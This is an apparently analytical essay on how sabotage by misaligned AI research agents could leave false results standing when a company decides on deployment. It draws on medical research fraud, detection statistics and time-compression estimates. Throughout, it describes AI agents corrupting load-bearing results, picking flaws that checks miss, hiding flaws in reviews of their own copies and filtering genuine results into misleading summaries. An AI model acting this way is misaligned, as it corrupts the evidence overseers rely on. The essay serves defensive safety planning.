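If doctors followed the guideline equally often throughout, somewhat more than half of any harm came after November 2011. With 10% use and a 27% higher risk, there would have been about 2,500 deaths in Britain before that month and 3,300 after it. These numbers are only illustrative. Many doctors probably became more cautious once they heard about the investigation, which would reduce the second figure. Both figures would be much lower if an earlier start is safe.

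### Starch: one author's share of the evidence

Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors give through a drip to restore blood volume, often in surgery or intensive care. *Choices in fluid type and volume during resuscitation* describes how the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt published much of the original data showing that patients did better with it. Investigators discovered that much of this data was false, and journals retracted the studies.

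Large trials by other researchers did not find the benefit. A 2012 trial by Perner and colleagues, in 800 patients with severe sepsis, found more deaths within 90 days with starch than with a simpler salt solution. Another trial, in 7,000 intensive care patients, found no difference in deaths between starch and saline. Meta-analyses, including one by Zarychanski and colleagues, also supported the conclusion that starch does not save lives.

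The harm here is harder to date than in the beta-blocker case because doctors had no single rule for choosing fluids. They also had reasons other than Boldt's work to use starch. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* notes that many people credit the manufacturers' marketing for its use. It also criticises the selective publication of outcomes from a trial of 174 sepsis patients that some doctors cited in favour of starch. Removing Boldt's papers would not have corrected that selective reporting.

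False studies can do particular damage in a meta-analysis, because a reader sees one average and may never look at the trials behind it. The beta-blocker trials show how little false data this can take. A common way to combine two results is to weight each one by its precision:

ln(RR) = [w₁·ln(RR₁) + w₂·ln(RR₂)] / (w₁ + w₂), with w = 1/SE².

RR is the risk ratio and SE is the standard error of its logarithm, which gets smaller as a trial records more deaths. The Imperial group's nine trials gave a risk ratio of 1.27 and a weight of about 73. The two DECREASE trials that reported deaths gave 0.42, meaning that beta-blockers cut deaths by more than half, but they were small and have a weight of only about 3.5. Combining the two gives

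exp[(72.6 × 0.239 − 3.5 × 0.868) / 76.1] ≈ 1.21,

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.51.

The estimate moves only a little, but the interval now includes 1. A committee looking for statistical significance would therefore no longer find an increase in deaths, even though DECREASE has less than 5% of the weight. Something like this seems to have happened in 2009. The Imperial group argued that including DECREASE made the effect on deaths look neutral, which let the guideline committee concentrate on the reduction in non-fatal heart attacks.

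A safety assessment that averages many experiments could have the same weakness. If most of the evidence suggested a small danger, a few corrupted results could hide it, even if none of them looked very important.

Some reviewers now deal with this by excluding a researcher's other papers along with the retracted ones. *Hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 for volume replacement therapy in surgical patients*, a later meta-analysis, lists Boldt by name among its exclusion criteria. The Imperial group similarly excluded the whole DECREASE series, including the first trial, which nobody had investigated. This may discard some honest work, but reviewers don't have to prove each paper false before they stop using it.

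### Why one correction took days and another took years

The Surgisphere paper was unusually easy to check because anyone could compare its claims about whole countries with official statistics. It also appeared when a huge number of researchers were working on the same disease, and some of them had trials that were losing participants because of the paper.

The beta-blocker trials contained no such obvious impossibilities. Checking them required the hospital's own records, and many of those were missing. The investigators could not find any case record forms for DECREASE V, a trial of 101 patients. Their inquiry also went back only ten years, so it did not cover DECREASE I, the most influential of the trials.

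The missing records had opposite effects in the two cases. Surgisphere's co-authors treated its refusal to open its database as a reason to retract. DECREASE I stayed in the literature because nobody could establish whether it was sound, and in 2014 the editors of the *European Heart Journal* still described its validity as uncertain. Much of the difference in speed may be because Surgisphere had to show that its data were sound, while DECREASE I would stand unless someone showed that it was unsound.

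Changing the European guideline also required more work than lifting Solidarity's pause. Solidarity's small executive group could meet on a Saturday, and lifting the pause returned the trial to its existing protocol. The European guideline covered every aspect of heart care around surgery, and dozens of experts had written or reviewed it. When critics asked for changes, the society replied that the guideline was the result of a group discussion and drew on many studies. It then left the formal change to the next full edition. Cole and Francis wanted guideline committees to have a way to make amendments quickly, and the Imperial group proposed in its meta-analysis that people be named in advance who would commit to retracting harmful advice immediately.

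Scientists also disagreed about what should replace the guideline. Discrediting DECREASE removed the evidence that beta-blockers saved lives, but it did not show what happens when patients start them a week before surgery. Similarly, a company that discards a corrupted safety test still doesn't know whether its model is safe.

The type of error probably also mattered. Surgisphere's paper reported a danger and stopped something many people wanted to continue, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes. DECREASE reassured doctors about a treatment they already liked. A false result that makes an AI system look safe would be closer to DECREASE, because it would let a company go ahead with its plans.

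### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers could measure what the treatments did to patients, though it was difficult. In POISE, beta-blockers were associated with about one extra death for every 125 patients. No surgeon would notice that from experience, so detecting it took a randomised trial with thousands of patients. Researchers could run that trial because death is easy to count and a drug works the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

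An AI company can't deploy a possibly misaligned system in half the world and compare the number of disasters with the other half. The kind of evidence that corrected medical practice in 2008 and 2012 may therefore be unavailable for the most important questions in a safety assessment.

A company has some advantages over the investigators in Rotterdam, since it can keep complete records and order reruns. But these would not necessarily help it recover from a decision it had already made.

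Medical decisions are also unusually easy to stop repeating, because each operation is a new decision about a new patient. The 2014 guideline came too late for patients who had already died, but it could protect people who had surgery the following week. By contrast, if a company has handed its safety research to a misaligned model, that decision will still affect its next project.

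## Why sabotage is harder to correct in time than honest error

The running example gave a 22% chance that a load-bearing error would still be uncorrected on decision day. That figure assumes corruption is spread randomly across results, so only 2% of the corrupted results are load-bearing. Honest mistakes might be spread that way, but an agent that wants a particular decision has little reason to corrupt results that won't affect that decision.

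Suppose half the corrupted results are load-bearing and nothing else in the example changes. The agents still corrupt 52 results in a year, and 12.4 of them still stand when the company decides. About 6.2 of those are now load-bearing, so the chance that at least one stands is

1 − e^(−6.2) ≈ 99.8%.

The decision will almost certainly rely on at least one wrong result. The programme produces only 104 results a year that decisions depend on, and the agents have corrupted 26 of them. A random sample of the programme's whole output would still look fairly sound, because only about one result in a hundred would be corrupted.

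The figure of one half is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Shenoy and colleagues, whose human saboteur planted 33 flaws in AI safety projects, 17 of them load-bearing for a project's headline conclusion. But the saboteur was asked to change the conclusion, and one project's conclusion is an easier target than a company's deployment decision. An agent may not know which results the decision will depend on, since the company may not know yet either. If only a tenth of the corrupted results were load-bearing, about 1.2 of those would still stand on average, and the chance of at least one standing would be 71%.

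Targeting also makes a low sabotage rate much less reassuring:

| Inputs | Chance if corruption is random | Chance if half is load-bearing |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1%, q = 0.9, L = 8 weeks | 22% | 99.8% |
| s = 0.1%, q = 0.9, L = 8 weeks | 2% | 46% |
| s = 0.1%, q = 0.42, L = 17 weeks | 7% | 84% |

An agent that corrupted about two results a year, one of them load-bearing, would be as dangerous as agents that corrupted 52 at random.

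### Checks, delays and shared causes

Sabotage can also lower the catchable share, q. A company might estimate q by counting how many honest mistakes its checks catch. But if a saboteur knows what the checks cover, it can choose errors they are likely to miss, and the estimate will be too high for deliberate errors. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, human reviewers completely missed 16 of the 33 flaws.

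Correction latency, L, can rise because finding one flaw does not always fix the result. In one of the sabotaged projects, four of five reviewers fully identified one of the three flaws that undermined the result, and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two. A company that repaired only the flaw it knew about would still have a false result, and might trust it more. *The Lancet*'s first correction to the Surgisphere paper had a similar effect, since it addressed only one of ten concerns.

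Sabotage can make errors correlated. Many copies of one model may share a hidden aim and so push many results in the same direction. If six false results all support deployment, correcting one might not change the decision, because the other five would still seem to support deployment.

Reviewers can miss the same flaws, too. Shenoy and colleagues scored each review by how well it identified the planted flaws, with half credit for a partial answer. One human review scored 22% on average, and the best answers from two reviews together scored 34%. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, two reviews would have scored about 39%. The gap is modest, but these reviewers were different people, and two copies of one model would probably miss more of the same flaws. A misaligned model reviewing its own copies might also not report the flaws it found. Using different kinds of reviewer can help.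 GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that every human had missed.

### Honest AI errors can be hard to spot as well

Sabotage is not the only source of errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why even the honest errors of AI agents may be harder to find than those of human researchers:

1. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice.
2. Agents make mistakes that a person would not make, such as the revealing file name, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Models can also recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so a test might give itself away in places no reviewer would check.
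3. Agents with the same weights and training make correlated errors.
4. Agents produce a great deal of research. This puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly, and gives a safety assessment more evidence in which to hide complicated dependencies.
5. Some arguments about very capable systems may rely on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case no reviewer could identify the error.

The first two reasons would lower q or lengthen L, and the fifth could make some errors impossible to catch. So an honest programme can have most of the problems of a sabotaged one, except deliberate targeting. Even that difference is one of degree, since false good news tends to last longer, as it did with beta-blockers.

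Correlation between papers can badly distort a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten favourable papers that share one assumption. They suggest this assumption might be the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the agent isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 9,000.

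Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case all ten papers would come out favourable whatever the truth. The probability of scheming is then

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / [0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) + 0.9] ≈ 1.1%,

or about 1 in 90. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. The company would do better to spend the effort on testing the theory.

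Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors within a piece of research from errors in combining several pieces. The second kind can mislead a company even when every paper reports its uncertainty correctly. Dependencies between papers can be hard to map, because a group of papers may depend on one another even though no two of them seem related. These dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

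A company could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers. But if an agent chooses those papers, the company has to trust the agent's judgement instead, and that choice would be an obvious target for a saboteur.

### The smallest bias that checks can catch in time

Some sabotage might shift many results slightly instead of making a few badly wrong. A long series of checks might reveal it, though no single check would. Statisticians call this problem sequential detection, where the aim is to notice as soon as possible that a stream of measurements has changed, without raising too many false alarms.

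Suppose a trusted team repeats some of the agents' measurements and records the difference each time. If the agents are honest, the differences average zero, with random noise of standard deviation σ. If the agents start to bias their results, the average becomes δ. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running score. After a check that finds a difference of x,

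new score = max(0, old score + (δ/σ²) × (x − δ/2)).

The added term measures how much better the bias explains x than honest noise does. While the agents are honest, the term is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. Once the bias begins, the score rises by an average of δ²/(2σ²) per check, and the team raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 measurements. A person could not see the change in a plot of the data, but CUSUM detected it 60 measurements after it occurred. A lower threshold would have reacted faster but caused a false alarm at measurement 112.

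Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such method can be. According to *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012), Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge methods by their longest average delay, whatever the data looked like before the change, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by this standard. Lorden's bound on the delay, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) sets out, is approximately

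ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of checks between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each check supplies after the change.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the bound this way: to keep false alarms rare, the tester must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation supplies D units. In that paper, the tester is trying to detect when a language model starts making things up, and each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the tester needs about 4.6 units, so the bound is between one and two tokens.

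A subtle bias in research results would supply far less evidence. For normally distributed noise, D = δ²/(2σ²), so

checks needed ≈ 2σ² × ln(γ) / δ².

Halving the bias means four times as many checks. With n checks between the start of the sabotage and the deadline, the smallest bias the team should expect to catch is about

δ ≈ √(2σ² × ln(γ) / n).

For σ = 1 and γ = 100, this is 0.30 with 100 checks and 0.61 with 25. Suppose the team repeats two measurements of a model's honesty score each week, and honest repeats typically differ by 2 percentage points. If the sabotage starts 50 weeks before the decision, the team can plan on catching a bias of about 0.6 points. If it starts 12 weeks before, the figure is about 1.2 points. Either bias could matter if the score is close to the company's limit.

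This is a planning bound for the programme and not a guarantee. It is also quite cautious here, because Lorden's result applies when false alarms are very rare. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a version of CUSUM that watches the data continuously. In the notation used here, with h as the alarm threshold,

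γ = (2σ²/δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2σ²/δ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1).

With γ = 100, a bias of 0.30 takes about 25 checks to detect on average, not 100, and a bias of 0.61 takes about 12, not 25. (By the same formulas, the example from Xie and colleagues would take about 230 measurements on average, so 60 was lucky.)

The team may need the extra margin because detection will sometimes take much longer than these average delays, and because the formulas assume the team knows the size of the bias in advance. *Beyond boundaries* describes a version of CUSUM that estimates the size as it runs and does about as well, but again only when false alarms are very rare.

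With a γ of 100, a team making 100 checks should also expect about one false alarm even if every agent is honest. If an alarm would stop the whole programme, the company might prefer one false alarm per 10,000 checks. The planning figures would then rise to 0.43 for 100 checks and 0.86 for 25 checks.

CUSUM can't detect a bias that the repeated measurements share. If the agents and the trusted team both use a test that doesn't measure honesty, the differences between their results will average zero however misleading the test is. CUSUM is also poorly suited to catching a saboteur that corrupts a single important result, because there is no series of small differences to add up.

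### One biased researcher among honest ones

In the examples so far, decision makers stop relying on a false result once someone corrects it. Philosophers of science have modeled a harder situation, in which a biased participant keeps adding evidence while everyone else tries to find the truth.

In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner model a community of honest researchers who learn from one another's results, and add a biased researcher who never changes course and whose data favour the wrong answer. The community never converges on the truth because the misleading data keep coming. Without the biased researcher, the honest researchers can eventually settle the question.

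Holman and Bruner explore two remedies. One lets researchers choose whom to trust. The other has them ignore results that are very unlikely given what they already believe, which helps most when studies are large enough for biased data to stand out. But ignoring unlikely results works in their model because most of the community is honest. If most of a programme's agents are copies of one misaligned model, the honest results could be the ones that look unlikely.

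*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a situation closer to a deployment decision, because the people in it base their decisions on research that others carry out. Its example is the American tobacco industry, which from the 1950s publicised independent studies that happened to suit it and funded its own studies, publishing only the favourable ones.

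In their model, scientists compare two options. They know that option A works half the time, but they don't know that option B is slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random opinion and tests whichever option seems better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Policymakers begin by doubting B. They do no research, but update their beliefs on what some of the scientists report. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes only those that favour A to the policymakers.

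In many settings, the scientists correctly conclude that B is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse. The propagandist doesn't need to falsify anything. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of honest studies will make B look worse than A. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than 0.1% will.

An agent could make sabotage survive replication by choosing which genuine results to put in a summary. A team could rerun and confirm any of those results, and the summary would still be misleading. To catch the problem, the company would have to compare the summary with the results the agent left out.

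In the model, policymakers do better when they listen to more scientists and when studies are larger. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers can still listen to only a few, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more stray results to choose from. A company that adds many research agents without adding reviewers could have the same problem.

The effect of time is less obvious. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war, in which a policymaker's belief in the better option changes each round by roughly

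new belief = old belief × Y_S × Y_P.

Y_S is the scientists' influence, which is always above 1, and Y_P is the propagandist's, which is always below 1. If the product of Y_S and Y_P is above 1, the policymakers are moving towards the truth, and a longer debate helps them. If it is below 1, they are moving away from the truth, and their beliefs get worse the longer the scientists take to agree.

Their simulations show both patterns. When B worked 70% of the time and each scientist ran 20 trials a round, policymakers did better with a sparse network of scientists, which took longer to agree. When B worked 55% of the time and each scientist ran five trials, policymakers did better with a fully connected network, which agreed sooner. Zollman had earlier found that slow agreement often helps scientists because it keeps them from settling too early on a wrong answer. Slow debate can therefore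 help researchers even when it harms the people waiting to decide.

In the standing-error formula, more time always helps with any given catchable error, so the formula does not include this effect. The propaganda model is much simpler than a real company, and its policymakers never suspect that anyone is filtering the evidence. Still, the model is a good reason not to assume that a longer research programme will be more accurate if a saboteur controls what decision makers see.

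### What limits a saboteur

A saboteur that wants to change a conclusion usually has to know what the honest conclusion would be. If it guesses wrong, it may waste its effort or push the result towards the truth. Shenoy and colleagues let their saboteur see the honest results first, which they acknowledge may be more than a real AI saboteur would know. Their findings may therefore overstate how easy sabotage is.

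This would reduce the danger in the running example, but not enough. If half the attempts on load-bearing results failed because of bad predictions, about three load-bearing errors would still remain uncorrected on decision day, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%. The protection may also weaken over time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers might train agents to predict the results of alignment experiments, hoping to make them better researchers. An agent that learned this well would also be better at choosing what to corrupt.

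A stronger limit is that repeated sabotage leaves evidence. In the running example, the checks correct about 40 of the 52 corrupted results before the company decides. If investigators have a 1 in 20 chance of recognising each of these as deliberate, they have an 87% chance of discovering the sabotage in time. They can then stop using everything the agent produced. Correlation helps the company here, because one discovery casts doubt on all the results with the same cause.

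Sabotage that targets important results could also leave a pattern in the corrections. About 20 of the 40 corrected results would be important ones, compared with about one if the errors were random. A company could look for this pattern by recording how important each corrected result was. It would have to allow for how it assigns reviews, since reviewers who concentrate on important results will find more errors there anyway.

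A saboteur that seldom acts leaves much less to find. If it corrupts two results a year, one of them load-bearing, the chance of discovery by the same method falls to about 8%, but the chance that a load-bearing error remains uncorrected is still 22%.

False alarms make rare sabotage harder to identify. Reviewers in the study by Shenoy and colleagues knew that half the projects they could be given were sabotaged. If the true share were 1% and reviewers performed equally well, only about 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged, which is about 60 false alarms for every sabotaged project they caught. A company might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

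The best reason for optimism is that current models don't seem to sabotage research on their own. Shenoy and colleagues used a human saboteur partly for that reason, though they note that some models have shown signs of covertly underperforming. In the tests described in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK AI Security Institute found no clear sabotage, including in scenarios where the model faced replacement.

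A targeted saboteur could be dangerous at a rate of 0.04%, or two results a year. The institute's larger test could rule out only rates of about 1% or higher. Ruling out a rate of 0.04% with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 scenarios with no sabotage, and the models would have to behave in them as they do in real work.

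## How faster research changes the tolerable sabotage rate

Whether a company needs to rule out a sabotage rate as low as 0.04% depends partly on how fast it does research. If it has a year to check for false results, it can tolerate more sabotage than if it has six weeks.

The tolerable sabotage rate, s*, is the highest rate at which the expected number of standing errors stays within a limit the company has chosen. To find it, divide the limit by the number of errors that would stand on decision day if agents corrupted every result. With K for the limit and the other symbols as in the standing-error formula,

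s* = K / (r·[(1 − q)·T + q·L·(1 − e^(−T/L))]).

The running example has 5,200 results in a year. If agents corrupted all of them, about 1,239 would still be uncorrected when the company decided. With a limit of 12.4 standing errors, the tolerable sabotage rate is 12.4 / 1,239, or 1%.

That limit is the number of standing errors in the original example, so comparisons start from a tolerable rate of 1%. The limit is fairly lax, because it allows a 22% chance that a load-bearing error stands. A company that wanted to hold that chance to 5% would need a limit of about 2.6 standing errors, which would lower its tolerable rate to 0.21%. If half the corrupted results were load-bearing, the rate would drop further, to about 0.008%, which is less than one corrupted result in the whole year.

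### A year of research in six and a half weeks

Time compression means doing the same amount of research in less calendar time. Writing R for the total number of results (r × T), the formula becomes

s* = K / (R·[(1 − q) + q·(L/T)·(1 − e^(−T/L))]).

For a fixed amount of research, time affects the tolerable sabotage rate only through the ratio T/L. If the research, the checks and the deadline all speed up by the same factor, neither the ratio nor the tolerable rate changes.

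Suppose agents do the year's research eight times as fast. They produce 800 results a week, and the company decides after 6.5 weeks. A 1% sabotage rate still corrupts 52 of the 5,200 results. But if correction still takes 8 weeks on average, the decision comes before checks have corrected most of the errors they could catch, so about 37 false results still stand, compared with 12.4 at the original speed.

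| Programme | L | Standing errors at s = 1% | Chance that a load-bearing error stands | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 52 weeks | 8 weeks | 12.4 | 22% | 1% |
| 6.5 weeks, checking no faster | 8 weeks | 37 | 53% | 0.33% |
| 6.5 weeks, all checking faster except human judgement | 2.75 weeks | 23 | 37% | 0.54% |
| 6.5 weeks, all checking eight times as fast | 1 week | 12.4 | 22% | 1% |

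In the third row, two of the original eight weeks are human judgement that nobody can speed up, and the other six shrink to 0.75. Two weeks is a small part of a year-long programme but almost a third of a 6.5-week one, the same share as 16 weeks of a year.

To keep the tolerable rate at 1%, the compressed programme needs a correction latency of one week, which is impossible if judgement alone takes two weeks. Even if every other step were instant, the programme would have to last at least 13 weeks to keep the 1% rate. Compressing the programme more than fourfold therefore lowers the tolerable rate, however fast the agents are.

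The tolerable rate would be lowest if the decision came so soon that no corrections arrived in time. All 52 corrupted results would then stand, and the tolerable rate would be 0.24%, about a quarter of its original value. The rate can fall by a larger factor in a programme with better checks. With q = 0.99 and L = 2 weeks, only about 5% of the corrupted results would stand after a year, so losing all the corrections would cut the tolerable rate about 21-fold.

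A company might instead use faster agents to do more research by the same date. At 800 results a week for the full year, with the same checks, about 99 false results would remain uncorrected, and keeping that number to 12.4 would require a sabotage rate of about 0.12%. But the raw count may overstate the problem, because if the decision still depended on only 104 results, the chance that at least one of them was false would remain 22%. A limit on the number of false results therefore needs adjusting when output grows.

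The formula can also make a decision look safer than it is. Suppose AI capabilities advance twice as fast but safety research doesn't speed up. The company then decides after 26 weeks with 2,600 results, of which about 9.5 are standing errors. That is well within the limit, but the company has half as much evidence about a system just as capable as the one it would have faced after a year.

### Which parts of checking can speed up

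Suppose, for illustration, that the eight weeks consist of three weeks of work that agents can do, one week waiting for chips, two weeks of long training runs and two weeks of human judgement. If only the agents' work becomes eight times as fast, L falls to about 5.4 weeks. In the compressed programme, this raises the tolerable rate from 0.33% to only 0.38%. Agents that worked instantly would raise it to 0.40%. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a pattern known as Amdahl's law.

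Agents can already do much of the routine work. Rerunning the training for all 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study would take about 800 hours on a single chip, or eight hours on a hundred. Chen and colleagues also made reruns easier by using a monitor that compared each method's paper with its code and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. The monitor could read code far faster than a person, but it was a copy of Opus 4.8, the same model that proposed the methods, so it may have had the same blind spots.

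A rerun also has to be a good test, and someone has to interpret it correctly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design and interpret experiments in ordinary AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each of the eight open-ended tasks allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

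The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So the evidence that research is getting faster is stronger than the evidence that its final results are improving at a matching rate.

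The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant, which matters a great deal for checking. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, then discarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A company could require repeats, since repeating small experiments takes few resources. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure the noise in their own tasks.

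Safety research may also speed up less than these tasks suggest. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores available. But one would expect a drop, and researchers studying whether a model is scheming don't have a reliable score to work towards.

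Better prediction of experiment results could make some reruns unnecessary. The models in *TasteVal* closed half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best guess possible given random noise. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. A checking agent could then flag a surprising result within minutes. This would help most with honest mistakes, because a saboteur could choose a plausible false result.

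Some delays remain even when a company has plenty of agents and chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that serial and parallel computing are not interchangeable. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from earlier results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Finding out why a test gave the wrong answer may take five experiments, each designed after seeing the results of the last. If each takes two days, the diagnosis takes ten days, however many agents the company assigns.

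Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a similar distinction for whole research fields in a 2022 essay, *A note about differential technological development*. Soares thinks much alignment research needs one line of thought to develop over years, so faster progress in AI capabilities uses up time that extra alignment researchers can't replace. It's less clear how much this applies to AI agents, which can think faster than people as well as in parallel. Faster thinking would shorten a serial chain of reasoning but not a two-day experiment.

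Training runs are the hardest experiments to speed up. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines two obstacles to very rapid AI progress. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The paper argues that developers might overcome both obstacles, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

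The same improvements would also make checking faster. If developers learned to train a model in a week instead of two months, they could repeat its training in a week. But developers often use such speedups to train larger models, and repeating that training would still take two months. Checks also use chips that are needed for new research, and a company in a race has a reason to favour the new research.

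### The human share

Human judgement is harder to replace than agent labour, at least for now. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, tested whether models could judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time and Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 did better with more computing, scoring only 48% at its lowest effort setting. The benchmark has just 92 pairs, and choosing a promising proposal isn't the same as spotting a false result. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that an agent can take over the last two weeks of a correction.

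Keeping those two weeks from getting longer would be difficult. At 90 minutes per result, the company would need about four full-time reviewers to read 100 results a week and 30 to read 800. If it kept its original four, they would review only an eighth of the research before the decision, and the backlog would lengthen L for the rest.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes a choice between having people check everything, which slows the research down, and letting some work go unchecked, which hands AI systems the power to take over. Good methods for deciding when to trust an agent's work would make this tradeoff less severe, but the company would need them before the research sped up.

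Outside reviews give some idea of how long careful human judgement takes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had unusual access to data and held about fifteen interviews. In the compressed example, the company would have made its decision well before the reviewers finished.

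METR published a second review on the same day, 5 November, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a disagreement about a judgement call, and nobody suggests sabotage. Still, the public got this second opinion 16 weeks after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

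### How much compression to expect

Nobody has observed an eightfold compression. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If the running example's year shrank to match, with the same amount of safety research and no faster checking, the tolerable rate would be:

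| Speed-up | Length of programme | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 40 weeks | 0.86% |
| 2 times | 26 weeks | 0.65% |
| 3 times | 17 weeks | 0.51% |

At twofold compression, a company could recover most of the loss by speeding up everything except human judgement, which would bring the tolerable sabotage rate back to 0.88%. The eightfold case would be much harder to manage.

METR's estimate relied partly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80%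 of the acceleration.

Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scores from unreleased models make it hard to argue that the pace changed only in one jump, at the Mythos model, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support that argument. The result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

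By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true. AI might do a lot of useful work without raising the overall pace, for example if progress would otherwise have slowed. The situation may also have changed in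 the weeks between them. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than an assessment, and it doesn't show how much T has shrunk. Google and Anthropic may also be in different positions.

Forecasts of what comes next differ much more. The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

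Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. The probability that better choice of experiments would by itself sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes progress on small, easily scored tasks carries over to the much larger experiments at leading companies.

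Forethought has also estimated how much AI progress a software intelligence explosion would compress into less than a year. In such an explosion, AI rapidly improves AI software without needing more chips. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance of compressing more than three years of progress at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. The eightfold example is between these thresholds, closer to the upper one. It is a reasonable case to plan for, but not the most likely one according to these estimates.

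Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take longer, gave a median date of 2040 for it in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes an expert workshop where participants also disagreed. Some saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools, while others saw it as a path to full automation and rapid acceleration.

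These views matter a lot for how many years a company has to prepare, but somewhat less for whether it should prepare. Even twofold compression, which METR thinks may already have happened at one company, would cut the tolerable rate by about a third if checking didn't keep up.

### Detection times for nuclear material

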